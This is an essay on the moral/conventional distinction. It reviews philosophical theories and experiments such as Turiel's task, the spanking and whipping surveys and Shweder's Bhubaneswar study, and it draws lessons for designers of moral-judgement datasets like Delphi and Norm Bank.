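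| Categorical obligation | Does the rule bind people who don't care about it, and would it still bind them if the institutions changed? | none (legality covers only the law as it stands) |
| Others' welfare | Is anyone else worse off because of the act? | the care/harm foundation |
| Social harmony | Would people get on worse if this were common? | none |

The label for cultural pressure matches another proposal, that neighbours reproach people who break moral rules. But reproach doesn't distinguish moral rules from other rules, because neighbours also reproach people over matters of taste, such as an ugly fence.

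Reichlin (2024), in *The Domain of Morality*, observes that most philosophers who have tried to characterise morality accept some distinction between moral and conventional rules. Over several decades, however, they failed to agree on a feature that marks the distinction.

### Convention as coordination

A different approach is to define the other side first. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people want to match what others do and there is more than one way to match. Suppose that Ann and Ben drive towards each other on a narrow road. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's:

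| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann thinks there is a probability $q$ that Ben will keep left, keeping left is worth $q$ to her and keeping right is worth $1-q$, so she should keep left whenever $q > 1/2$. Her choice depends only on what she expects Ben to do. On Lewis's account, a regularity such as keeping left is a convention when almost everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers that everyone follow it as long as almost everyone else does. There must also be an alternative that people would prefer to follow if almost everyone followed that instead. All this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

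Rules against theft have a different structure. Suppose two neighbours get 2 each if neither steals from the other and 1 each if both do. If only one steals, the thief gets 3 and the victim 0. Each does better by stealing, whatever they expect the other to do. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, note that many moral norms, perhaps most, deal with conflicts of this kind.

Lewis's account therefore suggests an easy question for annotators: would a different rule do just as well if everyone followed it? People would presumably say yes about which side of the road to drive on and no about the rule against theft.

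Lewis's account fits etiquette less well, because a Lewis convention is a pattern of behaviour, while a rule of etiquette is a demand people make of each other. Southwood and Eriksson show that either can exist without the other. They imagine friends who meet for lunch at the same inn every Friday but would stop enjoying it if anyone felt obliged to come, so they have a convention without a rule. They also imagine a country where nearly everyone disapproves of urinating in public swimming pools but nearly everyone does it, so there is a rule without the matching behaviour. A dataset of verdicts records approval and disapproval rather than behaviour, so Lewis's theory can explain where some of the rules behind the verdicts came from, but it cannot sort the verdicts into moral and conventional ones.

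### Grounds in social practice

Southwood (2011), in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that criteria of form and criteria of content both face serious difficulties, and proposes to distinguish moral from conventional judgements by their grounds, that is, by how the person judging would justify the verdict. Conventional judgements are grounded at least partly in a social practice, while moral judgements are not. An Oxford don who thinks that one must pass the port to the left thinks so partly because that is what dons do, but hardly anyone thinks that murdering one's parents is wrong because people generally refrain from it. The don's judgement is conventional even if the practice has died out, as long as he believes that it still exists.

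This resolves the case of driving on the left in France, which looked like a mixed case because it is dangerous there and harmless in Britain. The French practice explains why the act is dangerous, but the judgement that it is wrong rests on the danger. W. A. Edmundson, reviewing Southwood's article in the online journal Jotwell, explains that a practice may trigger a moral principle without being the ground of the judgement. An annotator who answered only "Would it be wrong in other countries?" would say no, and a designer might then misclassify reckless driving as a breach of convention, like bad table manners.

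In one awkward case, Edmundson imagines a don who defends the port rule by appeal to a timeless value and never mentions what dons do. Southwood replies that this leaves out something essential, namely that the practices are *our* practices and we are attached to them. *On Moral Standing and Community* (2024) objects that moral judgements can express membership of a group in the same way, at least where people disagree about moral principles.

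A more serious difficulty is that some philosophers think much of morality itself rests on practices. Nieswandt's *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?* includes Hobbes, Rawls and Anscombe among those commonly read this way. On such views, the practice of promising helps justify the duty to keep a promise. Southwood can reply that the practice only triggers a deeper principle, such as one against letting people down. This reply won't work for those Hooker describes as believing that morality rests on actual agreements, because they have no deeper principle, but there are probably few of them.

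On Southwood's account, a list of acts and verdicts is not enough to distinguish moral judgements from conventional ones. The same words, "you shouldn't wear that", may express a moral judgement from one person and a conventional one from another, so the designer needs each person's reason. That reason has to come from whoever gave the verdict, but the worker who categorised a rule in Social Chemistry could often only guess at its writer's grounds. The designer also needs to know which groups the annotators belong to, because Southwood told Edmundson that outsiders cannot make a group's conventional judgements. An American worker who calls it bad to pass the port to the right is presumably reporting the dons' rule rather than making a conventional judgement.

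### Taste and faultless disagreement

Taste does not fit this scheme, because a person can find a purple house ugly without any practice or principle in mind. If a neighbour finds it beautiful, the two seem to disagree, but neither seems to be making a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. It is hard to make sense of, because if "it's ugly" only means "I don't like it", the neighbours are describing themselves and do not disagree, but if it states a fact about the house, one of them is wrong. One response is that the sentence can be true relative to one person's taste and false relative to another's.

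Stich describes experiments that come close to a test for this. Researchers tell a participant that someone disagrees with them, and the participant can answer that the other person is surely mistaken, that possibly neither is, or that they might be mistaken themselves. One would expect "possibly neither" about the purple house, but it is also a natural answer about conventions. Two people who disagree about whether friends should kiss when they meet may both be right, one about France and the other about England. Their disagreement disappears once they say which country they mean, whereas adding "in this street" does not settle whether the house is ugly.

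Moral relativists believe that some moral disagreements are faultless too, so the test is not neutral between moral theories. Stich also lists a proposal at the opposite extreme, according to which people who share all their factual beliefs will make the same moral judgements, so if they still disagree, at least one of them is not expressing a moral judgement. This is hard to accept, because two people could agree on every fact about capital punishment, disagree about whether it is wrong, and both be making moral judgements.

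The main consequence for a dataset is that some items should have no gold label. If six annotators in ten find purple houses ugly, a majority vote counts the other four as mistaken, but they aren't, because this is a matter of taste. Delphi's discretionary label partly avoids this problem because it can record that the colour of a house is up to the owner, and people who disagree about purple may well agree about that.

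### Moral judgement as a natural kind

All these accounts start from what a philosopher thinks "moral" ought to mean or seems to mean. By contrast, Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that some words refer to natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whatever people believe about them, and that scientists discover what belongs to them. For example, people used the word "water" competently for centuries before chemists found out what water is. If "moral judgement" is a term of this sort, nobody needs to settle its definition before studying moral judgements.

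The argument begins with clear examples of moral judgements, such as those about unprovoked violence, and of non-moral ones, such as those about chewing gum in class. Psychologists then look for properties that most of the moral cases share and most of the non-moral cases lack. If they find several, they then have to show that these properties occur together because of how the mind works and not by coincidence. If they succeed, the properties define the kind, and psychologists can use them to correct intuitions about particular cases, just as biologists corrected people who thought that whales were fish.

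Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, develops this argument in most detail. On Kumar's theory, to judge something morally wrong is to think of it as wrong in a way that is

1. serious,
2. general, so that it holds in other places and times,
3. independent of authority, and
4. objective, so that at least one side in a disagreement must be mistaken.

None of the four features is strictly necessary. They form what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Members of a biological species resemble each other in this way, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. Similarly, a judgement with most but not all of the features is still a moral judgement, though an atypical one, and a judgement with fewer is a borderline case.

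Kumar leaves harm off the list because someone who thinks that God's will makes acts wrong still has a view about morality. On this account, the patriot who objects to cleaning a toilet with the national flag is making a moral judgement if they consider the act seriously and objectively wrong, whoever permits it and wherever it happens. Other people may think that the patriot is taking a matter of convention too seriously. If they are right, the patriot's judgement is mistaken, but it is still a moral judgement.

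A prudential judgement can also have all four features, however. Drinking soy milk with a severe soy allergy is a serious mistake in every country, whatever any authority says, and anyone who denies this is wrong. Kumar avoids counting such judgements as moral by limiting the theory from the start to a social concept of morality, which is about how to get along with others and leaves no room for moral duties to oneself. This limit is reasonable in a theory meant to separate morality from convention. But a designer who used only the four features to filter a dataset would keep a good deal of health advice, so annotators would also have to say whether the act affects anyone else.

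The defence depends on the experiments, because it needs the features to actually occur together. Many studies report that they do, but Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues found that some occur without the others in judgements about acts such as whipping a sailor 300 years ago. Kumar makes three replies. First, participants may accept a general rule against whipping but believe that the need for order on board outweighed it. Second, moral rules may apply much more widely than conventions even if they are not universal. Third, the features only have to occur together usually, so a few hand-picked exceptions are weak evidence against the defence.

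The reply about order on board is risky, because if a defender can always find some other consideration behind an awkward answer, no answer could count against the theory. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, raises this objection to a similar defence of Turiel. Stich objects that the word "usually" is unclear, since nobody has a list of all the transgressions that people have committed, and the possible ones are infinite. He adds that no study had tested all four features together.

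A large dataset of everyday acts could help with both of Stich's points, since "usually" would have a clear meaning within the collection. Suppose that each feature applies to half of the acts that people condemn. If the features were unrelated, $1/2^4$ or about 6% of the acts would have all four, another 6% would have none, and the other 87.5% would have a mixture. If the features always went together, half the acts would have all four and half would have none. Real answers would fall in between. Reddit quarrels would be a better sample than examples that researchers chose because they expected them to fit the theory or not to fit it, though they still don't fairly represent human wrongdoing. Testing Kumar's theory this way would require annotators to answer all four questions about the same act, and to include acts that nobody thinks of as moral matters. For now, the Stanford Encyclopedia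 of Philosophy calls the success of the natural-kind defence "very much an open question".

### Three kinds of sceptic

Edouard Machery's scepticism is the mildest. He denies only that Turiel's experiments have established that people distinguish moral norms from other norms, and he thinks research on morality suffers when it neglects this question. His example is *Braintrust*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland's book on the neuroscience of morality. Machery argues that she describes morality so broadly that much of her description would fit playing football, and that the book ends up being about social behaviour in general. Churchland defends her approach by saying that the concept has fuzzy boundaries. Machery answers that researchers can still say what a vague concept contains, as linguists have done for "mug" and "bowl".

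Machery, Stich and Joseph Henrich designed a questionnaire to find out whether people distinguish moral from non-moral norms. Participants read 20 statements about how people in various cultures think one should act, such as that fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach. They say whether they agree with each statement, then rate whether their own judgement is moral or of some other kind. If people do make the distinction, the answers should fall into two main groups. Three or more groups would suggest that people sort norms in some other way. Machery had no results to report in 2012, and he pointed out that some languages seem to have no word for "moral", which makes it hard to ask their speakers the question. On his approach, a dataset of moral judgements would need annotators who classify their own judgements in a language that has a word for "moral".

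Stich thinks that attempts to describe the ordinary concept of morality have failed. He adds that they may have been misguided, because there is some evidence that religious and cultural groups have different concepts, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one group's. Proposals for a better concept were mostly sketchy and persuaded few people. He finds the natural-kind approach the most promising, but does not believe that Turiel or Kumar has found a real cluster of properties. If all three approaches fail, there is no fact about whether a rule on clothing or food is a moral rule.

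Failure to find a definition is weak evidence on its own. Philosophers have not agreed on definitions of knowledge or causation either, and Stich himself notes that most ordinary concepts have no strict definition. His case rests mainly on the experiments. He says it is too early to draw confident conclusions about how groups' concepts differ, admits that he is hardly an impartial observer of the disputes over his own studies, and presents the end of "morality" as what would follow if the search fails. The Delphi team's claim that no conceptually coherent distinction exists is stronger than the cited chapter supports. Stich also bets that the judgements people call moral will turn out to include several natural kinds. If so, designers should try to find out what those kinds are instead of asking annotators what is moral.

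In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris argues that people do not draw a meaningful distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. If they did, Sackris reasons, moral judgements should differ from other judgements in brain activity. Neuroscientists have found no brain area or process devoted to moral judgement, only general-purpose ones.

The first premise is doubtful, because people can tell even numbers from prime numbers and nobody expects a separate brain process for each. The argument has force against Turiel, who on Sackris's reading held that moral thinking has its own cognitive domain, but not against Southwood, whose account requires only a difference in people's reasons. Sackris expects some readers to reject the argument from the brain, and falls back on the studies in which some of the features appear without the others.

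Parents teach toddlers "do not touch the electrical outlet" as absolutely as they teach "do not hit", but the outlet rule becomes less important as the child grows up. Sackris concludes that how people treat a norm probably depends more on the context than on the norm's content. A dataset built on this idea would include the same rule in many contexts and record who says it to whom and on what occasion. Social Chemistry partly does this by pairing rules with situations, although most rules have only one. Sackris would not object to a dataset that included rules about hitting, outlets and funeral clothes together. But he recommends the terms "normative judgements" or "value judgements", and on his view the dataset's designers would have no grounds for calling its contents moral.

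## Experiments on whether people separate morality from convention

Kumar's natural-kind defence and Stich's doubts about it rest on the same experiments, most of which use a test called the moral/conventional task. Turiel designed it in the 1970s to test his suspicion that young children already distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who had dominated the study of moral development, held that young children have only one idea of a rule. On Kohlberg's account, a four-year-old who calls an act wrong means little more than that people get punished for it, and learns to separate morality from convention years later. Such a child would put everything forbidden into a single category, much as Delphi's designers did with the label "negative".

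### The four questions

The experimenter tells a short story about someone who breaks a rule and then asks about it. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, break the task down into four questions. Here they are with typical answers for a standard moral case and a standard conventional one:

| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pyjamas to school |
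|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong, and how serious is it? | Yes, and it's serious | Yes, but it's less serious |
| What if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Still wrong | Then it's fine |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | Not if they allow it there |
| Why is it wrong? | "Because it hurts" | "You're supposed to wear proper clothes" |

The child calls both acts wrong, so the first question can only show a difference in degree. In the second, the experimenter asks the child to imagine that there is no rule. A child who objected to the pyjamas because of the dress code then has no reason to object, but a blow still hurts. The third question removes local custom in the same way. If the child still calls the act wrong in both cases, the researcher classifies the judgement as moral, and if the child no longer calls it wrong in either, as conventional. Some people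 give one answer of each kind and fit neither class, and many of the later disputes are about how often this happens.

The fourth question is a check on the others. Turiel predicted that people would explain their moral judgements by citing harm, injustice or someone's rights, and their conventional ones by citing custom, authority, punishment or the need for order.

### Children and clear cases

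From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers ran the task many times with acts they considered obvious examples of moral or conventional violations. The moral violations included unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property, and the conventional ones included chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results overwhelmingly matched Turiel's prediction, and most children separated the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday, contrary to what Kohlberg and Piaget had claimed.

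*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies of preschoolers in this tradition. Three-year-olds in these studies consider hitting wrong even if teachers or parents allow it, but think using first names is fine if a teacher agrees to it. Their behavior also reflects the distinction, and this evidence doesn't depend on their understanding a hypothetical question. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule but not a conventional one. They also enforce moral rules on outsiders, but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

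Children develop the ability to separate morality from convention gradually. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* (Caravita, De Silva and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that children can tell basic moral events from conventional ones at 34 months. At 42 months they also judge the moral breach to be more serious, and wrong whatever an authority says. Younger children are still more likely than older children to treat moral rules as depending on authority. In *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning* (Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues, 2019), 87 children and adolescents judged breaches that an authority figure had allowed. All three age groups were less willing to accept moral breaches than conventional ones.

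Pooled results from 18 studies of 2,707 children, whose average age was about seven, show a moderate difference between how children judge moral and conventional breaches. The difference is larger when researchers ask whether an act's wrongness depends on authority or whether it would be wrong elsewhere than when they ask how unacceptable the act is or whether it deserves punishment. Children also vary in how sharply they draw the distinction.

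Hitting is worse than wearing pyjamas, so perhaps children only track how bad an act is, and stick to their verdict more firmly when the act is worse. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker tested this explanation in work they presented at a conference in 2002. When they used conventional breaches that children considered as serious as the moral ones, the children stopped separating the two. If this result is right, the task may measure severity instead of a distinction between morality and convention. But if severity explained everything, the gap between moral and conventional breaches should be widest on questions about how unacceptable or punishable an act is, and the pooled results show a narrower gap there. One conference paper is not enough to overturn the pooled results, but it does show that researchers should match the severity of their examples, which they have seldom done.

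In 1991 Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb also tested harder cases, asking American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many of the students who condemned incest thought it would be wrong in other countries too, whatever the law, which is the moral pattern. But they typically justified their view by appealing to biology, religion, psychological normality or custom instead of harm or rights. Turiel and colleagues decided not to call these judgements moral, reserving the word for clearer cases. Researchers can define the word this way, but a dataset designer would find it harder because they have to give incest some label.

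### Spitting in a glass

The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed in 2002 that emotion explains why people treat moral rules differently from conventions. In his theory, people learn all their rules from others, but they treat a rule as more than a convention if it forbids something that would upset them anyway, such as hurting someone. If he is right, people should treat rules against disgusting acts the same way, even when nobody gets hurt.

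To test this, Nichols told participants about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water and then drinks it, and asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants' answers were more like those they gave about hitting than those about wearing pyjamas to school, but they justified their answers by saying that spitting was disgusting. In a second experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about disgust rated disgusting acts as more serious than low scorers did, and were less likely to accept the host's permission. Kelly and colleagues add that American children thought these acts would be wrong elsewhere too, but college students did not. The students' answers were therefore mixed, since they thought another country's customs could make spitting acceptable but a host's permission could not.

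Nichols had assumed that Bill harms nobody. When Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009, they asked whether anyone was negatively affected, and 71% of participants thought that the other guests were. These participants were more likely to judge that Bill should not spit even with the host's permission. Royzman and colleagues then gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story, so that thinking about Bill could not affect their answers. Disgust scores no longer predicted whether people would still condemn the act in a place that accepted it, and only their ratings of harm did.

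This is a serious problem for Nichols's theory and supports Turiel's, since people saw victims in the supposedly harmless case. But the causation could run in either direction, because people who already think Bill is behaving badly may look for someone he has hurt. In any case, ordinary people who say "it's disgusting" may also be concerned about others, even though the word doesn't express it.

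Kelly and colleagues ran their own test of Nichols's theory, using a story about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at a funeral. Of their participants, 74% thought this was OK in foreign cultures, and 56% thought it was OK among a small group in Northern California. They concluded that strong feeling does not stop people from making exceptions for other places. If the story was as upsetting as Kelly and colleagues assumed, the figures may show something more basic, that most participants felt upset and still didn't think anyone had done wrong.

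### Whipping, spanking and other adult cases

Kelly and colleagues' more important challenge concerned harmful acts. They noticed that researchers had tested Turiel's theory almost entirely on playground wrongs, such as pulling hair, even when the participants were murderers in prison. They suspected that adults would answer differently about slavery or corporal punishment, partly because the philosophers Bernard Williams and Gilbert Harman had suggested that people don't apply all their moral rules to distant societies.

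They put a "Four Minute Morality Survey" on the internet, and 1,635 unpaid volunteers completed it. Each volunteer read one story, answered whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. The same questions then followed about a changed version. In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children, although the law and the school's principal forbid it. In the changed version, the law and the principal allow it. About half the volunteers saw each pair in reverse order. Six pairs concerned authority:

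| Act | OK when forbidden | OK when not forbidden | Not OK even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% | 42% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% | 56% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% | 78% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% | 85% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% | 86% |

The two columns of "OK" answers differ for every act. If harmful acts always produced the moral pattern, the columns would match, because permission would make no difference. For spanking and the mock interrogation, the gap is too large to be explained by a few careless answers. In four of the six cases, though, most people still condemned the act when the authorities did not forbid it, as Turiel would have expected.

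Two more pairs tested whether people condemn harm in other times and places. Many participants thought it was acceptable for an officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes on a cargo ship 300 years ago, but not in 2004. In the slavery pair, 11% said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, but 89% of participants condemned slavery even in ancient Greece and Rome.

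The details of the stories weaken the conclusion. In the old whipping story, no law forbade whipping and almost everyone thought it appropriate, so date, law and public opinion all change together. Presentation order also had significant effects in all but three of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues did not know how to interpret these effects.

The spanking story has a different problem. Suppose a participant sees nothing wrong with spanking but thinks teachers should obey the law. This person will answer "not OK" when the law forbids spanking and "OK" when the law allows it. They object only to the disobedience, so they haven't let an authority decide whether hurting a child is wrong. The result is still useful for the dispute about training data, because it shows that people can condemn a harmful act on conventional grounds. But it is weaker evidence against the idea that the features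 of a moral judgement go together.

Kelly and colleagues could not fully test that idea, because each volunteer saw only one pair of stories. Nobody answered both the question about authority and the question about other times or places, so the study could not measure how often the same person's answers to the two questions differ.

Permission can also change the act itself. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that boxers waive their right not to be punched. Commandos who sign up for a course that officially includes rough interrogations may have done something similar. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, defend a theory that would explain such cases, which is that people treat harm as wrong for everyone, everywhere, only when they see it as unjust. Some readers may see whipping a man as fair punishment if he was drunk when he should have been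 on watch, but not if he was whipped for fun. The theory could be used to explain away any result that seems to contradict it, a danger that Machery noticed in an earlier defence of Turiel. Sousa and colleagues reduced this danger by varying how unjust an act seemed, and found that people's answers changed as the theory predicted.

### Seven societies

A later study, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015), avoided several of these problems. The researchers interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, a village in Ukraine, and urban California. They read out seven stories about plain injustice, such as a man beating his wife without provocation, a man cheating a stranger at market and a man committing rape. Participants rated each act by pointing to a five-point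 scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing first that an important local person had called it "not bad", then that it happened long ago, and then that it happened far away in another society.

In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they happened long ago or far away. A local authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, with weaker trends in the other three. Fessler and colleagues call this moral parochialism. They argue that it evolved because condemning a neighbour can protect one's reputation and deter future wrongs, while condemning someone in the distant past achieves very little. They stress that people still saw the acts as bad, just less so. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports the same pattern in Los Angeles and Seoul.

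Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa replied that the data supported the opposite conclusion, because only a minority of participants changed their minds about whether an act was wrong, and only a minority softened their rating at all. They also argued that wrongness is a yes-or-no matter, so a five-point scale was unsuitable. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues reanalysed the ratings as "bad" or "not bad" and still found the effect in six of the seven societies. They did not dispute that most people's ratings stayed the same, but argued that the changes went mainly in one direction. People who softened their rating outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for the past and eleven to one for distant places.

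Those ratios probably exaggerate the effect. The analysis covered acts that participants had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad", and those who started at "extremely bad" could only soften, so even random changes of mind would look partly like softening. However, Fessler and colleagues point out that a scale with only two grades of badness could miss slight softening. They also concede that some participants may have been reporting what people of another time or place would think. They reply that people tend to romanticise the past, so participants imagining their ancestors' views should have become stricter. This is plausible for sexual morals, but less so for wife-beating.

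The two sides disagree less about the data than about which question matters. When asked whether a serious injustice would still be wrong, most people say yes, but when asked whether it would be just as bad, a substantial minority say no. Moral judgements are not completely insensitive to distance, but a designer doesn't need them to be. It would be enough if permission usually made wearing pyjamas acceptable and usually left wife-beating bad. The seven-society study and the internet survey found that harmful acts don't always get the moral pattern, but neither included an ordinary breach of convention, so they couldn't test whether people treat harmful acts and breaches of dress codes alike.

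### Errors in the answers

To decide whether wearing pyjamas would be acceptable in an office where everyone had agreed to it, a person has to imagine that it would no longer annoy colleagues. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin describe this annoyance as a harm that depends on existing norms, whereas the harm of torturing a puppy would remain whatever the community thought.

In 2014, Royzman and colleagues gave American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who scored low were more likely to judge that harmless oddities, such as wearing pyjamas to work, would not be OK in another culture even if everyone there had agreed that they were. The researchers conclude that some of the people who seem to moralise a convention have not thought the question through.

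They may be right, but low scorers could instead have stricter views about dress. If the experimenter then pointed out that nobody in the office minded, someone who had misunderstood would change their answer, while someone with a strict view would not.

Poor reflection of this kind cannot explain the spanking and whipping results, because it makes people condemn harmless acts that everyone accepts, whereas Kelly's participants excused harmful acts that someone had allowed. It does mean that asking a dataset's annotators extra questions about permission would produce some false "moral" labels on manners. Designers could reduce the number by checking that annotators had understood the question. Fessler and colleagues did this in their interviews by quizzing each participant on the story and reading it again if the answers were wrong.

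### Prisoners who sort rules

If the task measures moral understanding, people who seem to lack it should do badly. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other inmates separated moral from conventional breaches, as most adults do, but the psychopaths treated both the same. Several philosophers took this as evidence that psychopaths do not really make moral judgements, and some concluded that courts should not hold them responsible for their crimes.

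Blair's result was fragile because each group had only ten people, and it was also unexpected. Levy explains that one would expect someone with no moral sense to treat hitting as a breach of convention and accept it once the teacher allowed it. Blair's psychopaths instead treated conventional rules as if no authority could waive them. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed, and that the safest answer in a prison is that everyone should obey every rule.

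Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in a 2012 study. They gave 109 inmates a list of acts and told them that half the acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, so an inmate could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything equally. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates sorted the acts, so this larger study did not support Blair's result.

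Levy objects that the new instructions also changed the question. Blair had asked inmates what they themselves thought, but an inmate who has to find the correct half of a list can succeed by guessing what most people think. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the inmates were working out other people's answers. Blair's effect also appeared weakly, since inmates who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did worse.

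This objection is a good one, and it applies to more than prisoners. Anyone who has heard enough people talk about hitting and dress codes can classify the first as moral and the second as conventional without caring about either, and in principle a language model could too. The objection also applies to annotators. Social Chemistry's workers predicted how many people would agree with each rule, and they also rated the act, which is closer to giving their own verdict. A designer who adds a question about permission should specify whether annotators are to predict other people's answers or give their own.

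### Who is mistaken?

A person can answer "still wrong" to every question in the task without thinking the matter is objective. Sousa and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks it wrong for any radio station in the world to play Britney Spears, but who admits this is only their own taste. The moral/conventional task would therefore fail to detect this general but subjective kind of judgement, which is one of the four kinds that critics want to separate.

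The disagreement experiments that Stich describes do better here because they ask whether somebody must be mistaken when two people disagree. In 2008, Goodwin and John Darley used such questions to compare statements about facts, ethics, conventions and tastes. People treated ethical statements as more objective than statements about conventions or tastes but less objective than factual statements, and their answers varied considerably from one ethical issue to another. Sousa and colleagues, including Goodwin, report that in such studies the great majority of adults think only one side can be right about unjust harms such as cheating and stealing.

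Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues argued that people think one side of a moral disagreement must be mistaken only when both sides come from the same culture. In their first study, participants read about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by, and about two judges who disagree over whether this was wrong. They rated the statement that at least one judge must be mistaken from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one belonged to an isolated tribe in the Amazon and 3.2 when one was an alien with a very different psychology, so participants seemed to become more relativist as the judges' backgrounds grew more different.

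Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants thought the tribesman and the American were judging different acts. Participants might have assumed, for example, that the tribesman took the stabbing for a ritual to which the victim had agreed. The researchers repeated the study with 615 adults, added questions about what each judge had understood, and found evidence that such assumptions affected the answers. When they rewrote the stories to rule out these assumptions, most participants again thought that only one judge could be right. The original stories were short enough that people could fill in facts that changed the moral question, and the descriptions in Norm Bank are usually even shorter.

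In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, Deutchman and Yang (2026) studied why people follow rules rather than who is right about them. They assigned each of 535 people to one of five kinds of norm: conventional, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. For eight behaviours of that kind, each person rated how important the norm was, whether they would follow it for its own sake (meaning they had internalised it), and how much their choice depended on what others did or could see.

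Harm norms were generally the most internalised and conventional norms the least, as Turiel would expect. Part of the difference in motivation between harm norms and several other kinds was associated with how harmful people thought the behaviours were. But Deutchman and Yang assume that internalisation comes in degrees, and mention "please" and "thank you" as conventions that people have clearly internalised. Their study can therefore rank the five kinds of norm, but it cannot show whether there is a sharp divide anywhere in the ranking. Designers also have a reason not to use motivation as a test of morality, since people follow some conventions even when nobody is watching.

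### What "is this wrong?" leaves out

Sousa and colleagues recruited their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which also supplied judgements for all of Norm Bank's sources, and paid them 40 cents for five minutes. Workers there can evidently say whether a disagreement has a right answer. If three-year-olds can say whether hitting would be all right with the teacher's permission, paid adults presumably can too, at least in clear cases. But they will rarely volunteer this information when asked only whether an act is wrong, because "yes" fully answers that question for both hitting and wearing pyjamas.

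A single question can miss how much people's verdicts depend on authority. In Kelly's spanking story, 95% of people answered that spanking was not OK when the law and the principal forbade it, and 56% did when they allowed it. A majority vote would give both cases the gold label "not OK", even though the verdict of at least 39 people in every 100 depended on whether someone in charge had forbidden the act. An annotator who sees only the words "spanking a pupil" has to guess whether it is allowed, and someone reading the label can't tell which the annotator assumed.

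## Comparisons across cultures and social classes

People from different places can assume different facts when they read the same short description. In the 1980s the cultural psychologist Richard Shweder argued that Turiel had mistaken a Western way of classifying rules for a universal one. Much of the later dispute was about whether Shweder's Indian participants had a different morality or only different beliefs about what causes harm.

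### The widow who eats fish

In 1987 Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller published a comparison of two communities. One lived around a medieval Hindu temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, where the researchers questioned adults and children from Brahmin and low-caste families. The other was a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Participants judged 39 short stories about food, clothing, family roles, violence and much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of them:

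- A man walks up to a dog that is asleep on the road and kicks it.
- An eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies.
- A widow eats fish two or three times a week.

Both communities thought kicking the dog was morally wrong. The Americans saw nothing wrong with the haircut, the chicken or the fish. The Indians thought the son and the widow had done something seriously wrong, and their answers to the follow-up questions fitted the moral pattern. Shweder and colleagues found that people in Bhubaneswar treated hardly any rules as mere conventions.

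Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two communities disagreed about the facts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that a son who ate chicken so soon would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might have sex, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. An American who shared these beliefs would presumably object too. On this view, both communities condemn harming one's family, but the Indians believe that more actions cause such harm.

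The reply is well supported, since Shweder himself had reported the belief about the father's soul in an earlier paper. But nobody had asked the participants whether that belief was the reason for their judgement. They may have disapproved first and thought of a victim afterwards, as people may also do when judging the dinner guest who spits in his glass.

Turiel's group also objected to Shweder's method. Shweder had found little conventional thinking even among Americans, although the group's own studies of Americans had repeatedly found plenty. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports their objection that different questions might have revealed more conventional thinking in both countries.

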